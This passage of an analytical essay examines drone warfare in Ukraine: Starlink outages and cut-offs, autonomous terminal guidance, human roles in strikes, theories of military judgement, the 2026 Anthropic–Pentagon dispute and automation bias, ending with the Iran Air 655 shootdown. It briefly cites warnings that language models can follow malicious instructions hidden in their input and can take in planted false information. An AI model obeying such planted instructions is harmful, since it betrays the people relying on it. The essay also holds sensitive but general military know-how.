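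Aborting the mission, by landing or ditching the drone, avoids that danger. It also wastes the drone and may leave it for the opponent to capture, which is one reason VGI-9's targeting function needs a PIN code before each mission. Boats that stop can endanger others, as idle vessels did in the Navy's May 2025 exercise. The American directive still favours breaking off when a weapon can neither stay within its commander's limits nor reach an operator.

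The best response depends heavily on how long the interruption will last, which the machine cannot predict. Programmers can combine the responses, so that a drone waits for 20 seconds and then turns back, but an opponent who watches enough attacks can work out the rule. If the drones always turn back when they lose contact, jamming them protects the truck as well as shooting them down would.

### One network, many platforms

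If every boat in a fleet relies on the same network and responds to losing it in the same way, one fault can stop them all. In August 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen of the Navy's unmanned boats adrift off California for almost an hour, as Jeans reports, and operators could do nothing until the service returned. The failure did not require a fault in any of the boats, and adding more of them would not have helped.

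Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so it can lose some of them and keep working, but a fault in a shared part of the network can still interrupt service widely. On the night of 24 July 2025, Ukrainian units lost the service along the whole front for about two and a half hours. A SpaceX vice-president attributed the outage to a failure of software that runs the core network, according to NV's *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine's battlefield comms* (2025).

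Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours* (2025) reported that some drone units delayed their missions. Others continued, and Robert Brovdi, who by then commanded Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that crews flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Reuters' *Ukraine says Starlinks global outage hit its military communications* also quotes Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose company OCHI collects video from thousands of drone crews. He said that without the internet the ability to fight was "practically gone". Brovdi's account suggests that Dmitriev overstated the effect of an outage lasting a few hours, although he may be right about a longer one.

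Another outage along the entire front began at 7:28 a.m. on 15 September 2025 and lasted 30 minutes, according to Mezha's *USF commander reports Starlink outage across entire front line* (2025). Army Recognition's *Starlink disruption exposes limits of Ukrainian battlefield reliance on U.S. private company* points out that Starlink keeps small units and targeting posts connected when cables are cut and mobile phone towers are jammed, so it was already their backup.

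### When somebody switches the link off

The owner of a network can also withdraw it. During Ukraine's counteroffensive in autumn 2022, Musk ordered a shutdown of Starlink over part of the Kherson region, according to unnamed sources cited in Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown over Kherson during Ukraine's 2022 counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and long-range artillery struggled to hit its targets. In The Asian Age's fuller account (2025), a Ukrainian military official blamed the blackout for the failure to surround Russian troops at Beryslav. Ukraine later retook the town, so losing the link only delayed its success.

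Russian forces lost access next. They had obtained Starlink terminals through third countries, and by the end of 2025 they were mounting them on drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the front, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) describes how a Russian unit, Rubikon, used the video links to hit moving vehicles on the highway from Pokrovsk to Dnipro, Ukraine's main supply route in western Donbas. In early 2026 SpaceX blocked the Russian terminals at Ukraine's request and limited the travel speed at which other terminals would work.

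Estimates of the effect vary widely. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung estimates that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40 percent less effective. A Ukrainian drone operator quoted in The Star's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) thought the Russians had lost half their capacity to attack. The Insider cites Ukrainian military counts of 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any of the next seven days. These figures measure different things, and weather or planning can also change the number of assaults from week to week.

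The Insider reports that the Russians kept some communications but made decisions and coordinated their fire more slowly, above all against moving targets. By the middle of the month their shelling had increased again, mostly against positions they had mapped long before, according to the League of Ukrainian Canadians' *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline*. A gun crew can fire at a trench using last month's coordinates, but it needs current information to hit a truck on a highway. Losing the link therefore most harms missions in which the situation changes between the decision and the strike, which are also the missions where a person's latest judgement matters most.

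On 14 October 2026, the restrictions hit Ukraine without warning. Drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connections when they flew fast. A Ukrainian corps described interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 kilometres per hour (The Straits Times, *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military*, 2026). A drone covers 300 to 670 metres in that time. The drones flew on but were harder to control, and units cancelled some missions.

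Other crews fared worse. A commander named Oleh told the *New York Times* that Ukrainian troops lost drones worth more than $1 million after their video feeds stopped on the way to Russian targets. NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption*, which relays his account, also reports a three-day halt in attacks. Ravid's (2026) *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* reports that the limits also hampered defence, because Ukraine uses satellite-linked drones to intercept Russian attack drones.

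Even the basic facts about the Starlink speed limits were hard to establish. Meduza dates a limit of 160 kilometres per hour to the first morning and a stricter one of 60 to 80 to the following day. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit* gives the reverse order, with 60 first and 161 by that evening, compared with speeds of up to 470 before. It reports that terminals stayed connected for two or three minutes after a drone exceeded the limit, so crews at first blamed the speed they were flying at when the picture disappeared. Losing contact looks much the same to a pilot whether the cause is a jammer, a hill or a decision in another country, but each requires a different response.

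The limits ended on 24 October, when the Ukrainian defence ministry measured stable connections above 400 kilometres per hour. Nobody has established who ordered the limits. ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026) reports that President Trump said the decision was not his, while two members of his cabinet denied any involvement by the administration. Musk first said that the US government decided such limits. *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026) reports that he later wrote that SpaceX had closed a gap that Ukrainian troops were using for drone strikes. An army can estimate how often a radio will fail from its past record, but past records help little in predicting political or commercial decisions.

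### Strikes with and without guidance

If lost links and difficult flying cause many of the failures, a drone that can finish an attack by itself should succeed more often. The best-known figures come from Bondar's study for CSIS, where she reports that autonomous navigation, including guidance over the last stretch, raises the success rate from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

She also writes that it makes strikes "three to four times" more likely to succeed, which does not match a rise from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent. Starting from 20 percent, the success rate rises 3.5 to 4 times, but starting from 10 percent, it rises seven to eight times. The midpoints of the two ranges give a factor of five. Her estimate that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine also suggests a gain of more than three or four times in most cases.

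How much guidance improves a drone's success rate depends on who would otherwise be flying it. Elsewhere in the study, operators put the success rate of most cheap first-person-view drones at 10 to 15 percent and that of highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 percent. A guided drone with a 70 to 80 percent success rate would be only about 1.4 to 2.7 times as successful as one flown by a highly skilled pilot. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting ordinary soldiers do what an expert could already do fairly well. Training for the autonomous functions takes between half an hour and a day.

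All these rates come from interviews. Bondar notes that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, which makes a careless guess less likely, but people in the same industry can repeat the same number to one another. It is also unclear whether both rates count the same thing. The lower figures seem to describe whole missions, which can fail because of weather, a faulty explosive or jamming on the way. If the higher figure covers only drones that got close enough to lock onto a target, the comparison overstates how much the guidance helps. A proper trial would assign guided and unguided drones at random to similar missions and count every launch.

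The claim that guidance raises the success rate is still credible, because the mechanism is simple and the army keeps buying the modules. A guided drone can lock onto the truck from outside a jammer's 300-metre radius, and it has no signal delay during the final approach. But the figures don't measure how well a machine chooses targets. In the cases Bondar describes in detail, a pilot had found and confirmed the target before the guidance took over, so a person and a machine working in sequence achieved the higher success rate.

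### The link dilemma

A system that relies on a person's judgement loses that judgement when the link breaks. Opponents put their jammers around the things they most want to protect, so the third premise, that links often break in combat, is well supported. But the more often links break, the stronger the practical reason to build machines that can operate without them.

Operators of Ukraine's sea drones, for example, use satellite links both to steer the boats and to watch the video they need to classify targets, as the analyst Sidharth Kaushal explains in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025). An outage therefore interrupts both tasks at once. Onboard software can now do a good part of the steering, but classifying targets without an operator depends on automatic target recognition, which is much less reliable when conditions change.

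The number of successful Ukrainian strikes fell on the first day of the October limits, according to UNITED24 Media. Outages like this show that drones built around a link need it, but they do not show whether drones built to work without one would have done better on the same missions.

In a hypothetical example, a piloted drone succeeds on 80 percent of missions when its link holds and on none when it breaks, while an independent drone succeeds on 60 percent either way. The piloted drone is the better choice only where the link holds on more than three missions in four. The link may be that reliable on a quiet stretch of road but not 200 metres from a jammer, so an army could reasonably want a person involved for most of a flight but not at the end.

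This comparison counts every failure as equal, which favours the independent drone. A piloted drone that loses its link often just crashes, while an independent one that picks the wrong target may destroy a friendly vehicle. If a commander considers that mistake as bad as wasting ten drones, the independent drone has to be far more accurate before it is worth using. Weighing failures by their consequences can also favour the independent drone, as when an interceptor loses its operator and a Russian attack drone gets through.

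Dakota Digital Academy's opinion article *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the fragility of networks. It argues that one cyberattack could corrupt a whole force of connected machines at once, whereas a disloyal or mistaken soldier does local damage. It therefore recommends keeping more people in the loop and training them to fight with degraded communications. The training is sensible and would have helped on the night of 24 July. Adding people works best where they are on the spot, such as aboard a ship. Supervising an unmanned boat from the shore requires another link that can break or be attacked.

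### Cables, relays and backup links

Armies can ease the dilemma in several ways, most directly with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Neither radio jamming nor hills block its signal. Russia has a large advantage in these drones, which can work up to 50 kilometres from the pilot and sometimes farther, according to the League of Ukrainian Canadians' *'Don't believe in fairy tales'*. The pilot stays in control until impact, so autonomy is not the only answer to jamming. But the spool adds weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, and the cable can snag on trees or snap. Fibre-optic drones also cannot reach targets 200 kilometres behind the front, where Ukraine uses its satellite-linked drones.

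A relay, such as a second drone flying high above the first, extends the radio horizon. Bondar found that relays were not always available or reliable in fast-changing conditions. If several drones share one relay, an opponent who shoots it down cuts off all of them.

Better radios can help too. Skydio's older X2 drone used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming quickly cut its communications in 2022. Shield AI's V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft, which arrived in 2024, had more powerful links that hopped between frequencies. In a Ukrainian test later that year, it coped with seven jammers at once. It then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory, found an air-defence battery and sent back coordinates for a successful rocket strike. The aircraft also carried software for navigating without satellite signals, so its success was not due to the radio alone. The V-BAT costs far more than a first-person-view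 drone, and few armies would put such equipment on a drone they expect to lose that day.

Using several different kinds of link protects against the failure of any one of them. After the July outage, Brovdi called for more varied communications, and Dmitriev wanted local systems that do not depend on the internet. The Ukrainian drones that attack Russian oil refineries already used other links because Starlink doesn't work inside Russia, so SpaceX's speed limits should not have affected them directly. On 16 October, Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) was already covering the search for alternatives for the other drones.

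Backups are often worse than the link they replace. When Russian units lost Starlink, they relied more on radio, which is easier to intercept, and their own satellite terminals were slower and too large to hide easily. A link too slow for video may still be able to carry new coordinates or an order to cancel an attack. Separate links can also fail together if they share a weakness, such as a single ground station. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Jeans that the benefits of a cheap service available almost everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. His view is reasonable for an army with no equally good alternative, as long as its crews have practised working without the service.

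### Approval before the link is lost

The remaining remedy is to have the human decide before the link breaks. A pilot confirms a truck as the target from a kilometre away, and the drone's guidance system completes the attack despite the jamming. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. Little usually changes in that time, so the pilot's approval is still a good guide to what the drone will hit.

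Approval becomes less reliable as the gap grows. The makers of the ZIR target-recognition kit say it can operate by itself for up to 3 kilometres, which would take almost two minutes at the same speed. By then the truck could have driven nearly 2 kilometres and pulled in beside a school. A tracker may follow it correctly all the way there but have no way to detect that the strike is no longer acceptable to the commander.

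Early approval preserves human input best against small jammers around a single target. Where jamming covers a whole region, the pilot may never see the target while the link works. The last human decision is then the choice of route, area and target type before launch, and someone makes that sort of choice for every weapon. Some developers now design drones that need no link at all.

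## What people still do in these systems, and whether it can be automated

A drone that flies without a link still needs people to choose the area and fit the explosive before take-off, and to work out after the strike whether it succeeded. Missions may need these people permanently, or only until the software improves. A job title such as "pilot" isn't enough to tell which, because most of the jobs combine several kinds of work.

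### One mission, job by job

Planning a short flight against the supply truck may involve little more than choosing a launch site and a route and guessing where the jammers are. A long-range strike takes far more planning. According to Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS, a Lyutyi operator receives 15 to 20 pages that describe the mission minute by minute, with satellite images, radar data and air-defence positions. Analysts, intelligence officers and special services contribute, and the operator doesn't know who wrote the target analysis. One target was more than 1,250 kilometres away, and the drone had to approach it against the wind and around obstacles such as pipes.

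An engineer prepares the payload and a pilot flies the drone, while another operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds. Someone confirms that the vehicle on the screen is the right truck, and a commander authorises the attack. After the strike, several operators can watch the same recording or live stream in VEZHA, Delta's video system, and log destroyed vehicles with screenshots. The footage can also help retrain the recognition software, but people must label it first. Ukraine's defence ministry had too few staff for this, so volunteers and private companies helped.

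The CSIS figure of three to six people for one first-person-view drone understates how many people a strike involves, because it leaves out the analysts who work on a long plan and the people who label the footage. It also includes an engineer whose work ends at launch, so fewer people contribute during the flight than the figure suggests.

Soldiers still take part in missions that send only machines onto the battlefield. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people operated the machines by remote control.

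The work itself is of three kinds. People bridge technical connections that are missing, handle exceptions, and set aims or accept risk. Most jobs include some of each, as these examples from the truck mission show:

| Job | Missing connection | Exception | Aim or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Combining reports from separate systems | Changing the route when a jammer moves | Choosing the truck over another target |
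| Preparing the payload | Making parts from different firms work together | Noticing damage | Accepting the danger to the crew |
| Flying | Steering to a point the drone cannot read from the map | Avoiding a new obstacle | Continuing with a low battery |
| Watching signals | Warning the pilot about jamming | Working out why the picture froze | Risking a jammed route |
| Confirming the target | Comparing the video with other reports | Recognising a decoy | Deciding how much certainty is enough |
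| Authorising the strike | Checking where friendly troops are | Cancelling when a bus arrives | Accepting the danger to bystanders |
| Assessing damage | Entering the result on the map | Realising that the truck was already a wreck | Deciding whether to attack again |
| Feeding data back | Labelling footage and sending it to developers | Finding a new kind of camouflage | Choosing which errors to fix first |

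### Bridging missing connections

Better engineering can remove most of this work. Detections from the Zvook microphones usually appear in Delta within 12 seconds, which leaves little time to copy them over by hand. Tsvok, Ukraine's defence AI chief, told AP that tightly integrated hardware and software could secure front lines within three to five years. His job includes promoting this technology, so the forecast may be optimistic, but he seems right about the direction.

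New equipment keeps creating new gaps, though. Ukraine approved 140 drone systems in the first nine months of 2024, or about one every two days. Unless engineers connect each one before it reaches the front, soldiers will have to fill the gap with radio calls.

Crews may also shrink by less than the work saved. Suppose four people each spend a quarter of their time passing on information. Automating that task saves one person's worth of work, but the unit can cut a position only if the other three people can take over the fourth's remaining duties. They may not be able to when those duties coincide with their own. For example, a pilot in the last seconds of an attack can't also investigate a strange signal.

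### Handling exceptions

Exceptions are harder to automate because each one may be rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 different mishaps each independently spoil one mission in 1,000. At least one would occur in about 9.5 percent of missions, or about 4.9 percent if engineers eliminated half of the causes. A unit that flies 20 missions a month would see any particular mishap about once every four years, on average.

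At Ukraine's rate of drone use, each of these exceptions could occur hundreds of times a month. If crews record what went wrong, engineers can learn from a large drone war about exceptions that a small force would hardly ever meet.

Even so, people have to turn those records into repairs. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) recounts the argument of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence project of the 1980s. Parnas pointed out that programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to change software, and that soldiers' trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on the walls. He thought military software became reliable through such changes in the field. A missile-defence battle would last 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time to make them.

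A drone flight is often shorter than that, but a drone war can last for years. Engineers can fix the software after one flight and use the new version on the next. Parnas's argument therefore supports keeping engineers near the front more strongly than keeping a pilot for every drone.

The value of human improvisation also depends on how serious a failure would be. An army may prefer to lose one cheap drone in ten rather than pay and protect a crew to save it. Protecting and rescuing people near the fighting can take a large force. CSIS notes that after Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, 155 aircraft took part in the operation to bring its two crew members home. But losing a large unmanned ship to a problem as minor as a seagull in the engine would be hard to accept.

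### Setting aims and accepting risk

Sensors cannot show whether a supply truck is worth a drone that could otherwise defend a trench. Software can compare the two uses only after someone specifies how much each matters. The best-known academic argument for keeping people in war starts from this kind of work, which its authors call judgement.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argued that AI makes people more important in war. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

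1. Making a decision involves data, prediction, judgement and action.
2. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper. Prediction here means filling in missing information, so it includes recognising a truck in a blurred picture.
3. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it tend to become more valuable. Cheaper bread, for example, increases the demand for butter.
4. Prediction is useful only together with good data and clear judgement, so cheaper prediction makes both more valuable.
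5. War often lacks both. Businesses work with common standards and enforceable contracts, while armies face violence, deception and political disputes.
6. Armies that rely more on AI will therefore rely more on people to provide judgement and look after the data.

*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, the authors' summary in The National Interest, illustrates the fourth step with the decision to carry an umbrella. A program can predict rain from past weather, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying the umbrella.

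An earlier essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), defines judgement more exactly as specifying payoffs, meaning how good or bad each result would be. Suppose recognition software gives a probability *p* that a vehicle is an enemy truck. Let *B* be the value of hitting an enemy truck and *C* the harm done by hitting anything else. If we ignore the price of the drone, an attack is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*).

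If a commander considers a mistaken strike as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold for striking is 50 percent. If another commander considers it ten times as bad, the threshold is about 91 percent. A vehicle that scores 80 percent is therefore a target for the first commander but not for the second, even though both have the same prediction. Better training data can improve the prediction, but someone still has to decide how to weigh a correct strike against a mistaken one.

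The argument is persuasive about where values come from, but less so about who has to be present during a mission. The 2020 essay itself gives automation the advantage where data is plentiful and the aim is clear, as in logistics. It has people and machines sharing intelligence work and planning, where data may be plentiful but judgement is difficult, and gives people the advantage in strategy and command, where judgement is difficult and data is also sparse.

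Targeting errors fall into a fourth category, in which the aim is clear but the data is poor. The strike on the supply truck mostly belongs there, because the unit knows it wants to hit military trucks and avoid buses, and its main problem is telling them apart. Under this scheme, a person is useful here largely because the data is weak, and better sensors could improve it.

### Writing judgement into rules

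Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that a commander can choose *B* and *C* before launch if people can define the conditions precisely. One human judgement then covers many cases, and decisions move towards the top of the organisation. They compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment, while diabetes or depression requires a doctor to consider the particular patient.

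Automating prediction can reduce or increase the demand for human judgement, depending on the share of cases that written rules can settle. Suppose analysts find 100 vehicles a day and a person judges each one, and new software then finds 1,000. If the rules settle 95 percent of them, people have 50 left to judge, half as many as before. If the rules settle 80 percent, people have 200 to judge, twice as many. At 90 percent, the number is unchanged. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents to change the problem whenever AI becomes good at solving it, which would keep creating cases that the rules don't cover.

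*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) treats rules as one form of control among several. It defines meaningful human control as requiring people to make all the moral decisions, with enough time and information to do so. A machine may carry out a decision that a person made earlier, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the ship a crew selected.

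An unmanned boat that attacks whatever it identifies as a threat is harder to classify, because the software has some freedom to interpret the order. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that people exercising control before a mission have time to think but know less about the situation they will meet, while control during the mission uses current information but may leave too little time. They recommend making as many decisions as possible in advance and keeping a way to adjust them.

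Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that insisting on control keeps people supervising details and wastes the machine's autonomy. They propose command instead, based on how many Western armies say they treat junior officers. A commander explains the purpose, limits and desired result, and the subordinate works out how to achieve it. This works well when communications are jammed because the machine doesn't need a constant link.

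It also requires the machine to understand the order. A lieutenant told to stop supplies on a road knows not to attack an ambulance, even if nobody mentioned ambulances. In their own comparison of command principles with machine abilities, Hepworth and colleagues find that shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative apply to machines only in some contexts, and that mutual trust does not apply at all.

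People may still need to decide what risk is acceptable, even though the same comparison rates accepting risk as suitable for machines. A program can calculate that a route carries a 30 percent risk of losing the drone without deciding whether that risk is acceptable. The commander can set the limit before launch.

If judgement becomes more valuable in this way, an army might need better-trained officers to write the orders but no pilots. Goldfarb and Lindsay could then be right that people are important, even if missions ran without human input after launch.

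### Newer models and more context

The 2022 article also appeared before chatbots were in wide use. A modern language model can read the rules of engagement, a message about refugees on the road and the latest orders, and consider them together. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that by February 2026 the American armed forces were using the company's model, Claude, for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected people and machines to share these tasks, so this use fits their theory, but it also shows how far machines have moved into work that requires context.

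A stronger version of the objection is that judgement can be predicted. With enough records of a commander's past approvals, a model might predict quite accurately whether they would approve the next strike. This would probably work best for routine cases. If ceasefire talks began this morning, yesterday's approvals would be a poor guide until somebody added the talks to the model's input.

Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, kept to the original thesis after chatbots had spread, arguing that AI cannot decide what is "worth killing and dying for" or how much risk to accept in dealing with a rival state. That limit is reasonable, but governments make those decisions long before a drone crew sees a truck. A defence of human judgement therefore applies less to individual missions the more it relies on such decisions.

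More context also gives an opponent more ways to interfere. Paul Scharre warns in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that enemies could plant false information for AI systems to find, and that language models can invent facts or follow malicious instructions hidden in their input. The cheap modules on small drones also cannot run the largest models, so a drone that uses one must reach it over a network and again depends on the communications link.

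### The misclassified soldier

Bondar said in Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that Ukraine doesn't put ethical questions first and has no regulation limiting military AI. Engineers could already install one chip for recognising targets and another for flying, and let the drone choose whom to attack, but commanders held back because the software made too many mistakes.

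In one case, the software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody was killed, but the people who saw the error concluded that they couldn't leave such decisions to a machine. A person continued to give the final confirmation, which Bondar said was "more from a safety standpoint rather than an ethical one".

This is good evidence that operational reasons alone can keep a person in the loop, but weaker evidence that the need is permanent. Bondar did not identify the system or say how often it made this mistake, and the officers she spoke to said they did not trust the technology "yet". Some Ukrainian drones have since attacked without an operator choosing the target.

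Part of the problem may also be that the software isn't connected to information a person would have. A person might recognise the soldier from his equipment, or might know from the radio that a Ukrainian patrol is in that field. Software with access to the patrol's position could catch errors that come from not knowing the patrol is there. But soldiers who constantly transmit their positions can reveal them to the enemy, and a position that is five minutes old may be worse than none.

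### What the officers argue

A human decision-maker can make the same mistake. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. The snipers reported movement and the machine-gun team confirmed it, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

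Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, nevertheless argues against letting machines make that decision. AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but Ramos wants it to inform the person in command. Ramos limits the argument to close ground combat, and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. A child crouching on a city street could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use behaviour and social cues to tell which.

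Ramos considers this limit structural. The essay is partly a reply to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and others who think more data and computing power will close the gap. Schmidt and Mark Milley, once the most senior American officer, jointly argued for military AI, so experienced soldiers do not all agree.

Ramos's story supports only part of the conclusion. Three human sources agreed and were wrong, even though the soldiers understood the situation in ways that software does not. The snipers were also drawing uncertain conclusions from what they could see, so AI's reliance on probabilities doesn't settle the matter either. The story better supports using a person and a machine together, provided they tend to make different mistakes.

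Others make the case in terms of effectiveness. The introduction to *Modern War Journal* (2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, warns that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk" and says that fighting wars requires integrating people and machines. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, wrote for CNAS that armed forces need rules for AI because they want their weapons to work as intended, whether or not autonomy is illegal or unethical. He also blames slow bureaucracy and purchasing, rather than ethical concerns, for holding back military AI.

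### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability became a matter of public dispute in 2026. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked for "unrestricted use" of Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

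Anthropic objected to surveillance mainly because of democratic values, but its objection to the weapons was largely practical. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not match the judgement of trained troops, but he accepted that they might one day be critical for national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and Amodei said the department had not accepted.

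Anthropic's statement gave no failure rates. It concerned large general-purpose models, so it is little evidence about a small program trained to follow one truck. Anthropic knows its own models well, but it has a reputation to protect and would share the blame if one of them attacked the wrong people.

The government's answer was mostly about authority. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official quoted by Fox News, said the military needed full access to any model in its sensitive systems and that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The military may have the authority to decide how a model is used even if the model isn't reliable enough for that use.

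On 3 March Secretary Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In their April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), the appeals judges attributed that decision to the company's refusal to authorise the two uses. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers told another court in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware.

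The lawyers were defending the government's treatment of a supplier, but their argument also matters for reliability. If the Pentagon can't inspect a model as it would a missile part, it has to rely more on trials and on people who watch the model in use. That is a reason to be cautious about giving such a model control of a weapon, whichever company makes it.

The judge in that case ruled against the government in August. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law on 25 September. The cases concerned the government's powers and the company's rights, so they did not settle the technical question. The American military confirmed using advanced AI tools in the war with Iran and said that people made the final decisions. How much protection that provides depends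 on how well those people can check the software's output.

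## How human supervision fails

A person who must approve each strike protects against software errors only if they reject the bad recommendations and accept most of the good ones. People often do this poorly, as much because of the job as because of the person doing it.

### What goes wrong, and when

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, an operator follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a haystack that the software has labelled a tank. In an error of omission, the operator misses something, such as a real tank, because the software raised no alert.

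Reliable software can make such errors more likely. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more of them with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a program is wrong once in 200 recommendations and an operator reviews 50 a day, the operator sees a mistake about every four days and learns in between that checking is a waste of time. Time pressure makes this worse because approving is usually quicker than investigating.

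Some operators make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) explain in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that people are especially prone to it when they know little about the technology or have seen it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. For example, an operator who has seen the software mistake a haystack for a truck may dismiss it when it correctly identifies one.

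Attention fades when a supervisor has little to do and important events are rare. After six hours of watching an uneventful screen, a soldier is a weak safeguard. Skill also fades without practice. If software flies the drone and finds the targets every day, the pilot practises neither task but still has to take over when the software fails, which tends to happen in fog, under jamming or against an unfamiliar decoy.

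Mode confusion occurs when a machine has several modes and the operator loses track of which one is on. A pilot may expect a drone to circle if the link drops, not knowing that it has locked onto a target and will attack instead. The danger is greatest if the machine changes modes by itself or shows the change only in a corner of the screen.

An overloaded operator doesn't have time to check everything, and falls back on summaries, first impressions and what colleagues report. Giving a bored supervisor more to do improves attention but makes overload worse, and an air-defence crew can go from boredom to overload within a minute.

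### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missiles. For the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), engineers used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what the consoles had displayed and which buttons the crew had pressed.

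The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with fighters. About three minutes later, the crew picked up an identification signal that they associated with Iranian F-14s. The Airbus was not sending that signal. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The operator's equipment picked up replies from a chosen distance, which did not change as the tracked aircraft moved. The operator had left it set to the airport, so a reply from there could look like one from the airliner, a problem close to mode confusion.

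One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label. The crew sent repeated warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies and got no answer. Captain Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. When it was 12 to 15 miles away, the crew member handling the air picture began reporting that it was descending, although his own display showed it climbing steadily. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor.

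The Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to find out how the crew could have misread a rising number. One explanation they offered was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is already sure what is happening rejects data that don't fit. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* quotes the investigators' conclusion that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role".

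Rogers's air-defence adviser could have caught the altitude error, because the correct figure was on the console in front of him, but he passed on the false report without looking. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he considered reliable. He placed too much trust in colleagues, not in a machine. Checking was also harder because the large screens that Rogers and his senior officers shared could not show altitude in real time.

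It is less certain that a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last false report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. The aircraft was flying straight at the ship from a military airfield and ignoring warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. Crist sent the adviser a letter of censure for failing to check the report. Crowe argued that nobody can double-check every report in combat, and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn.

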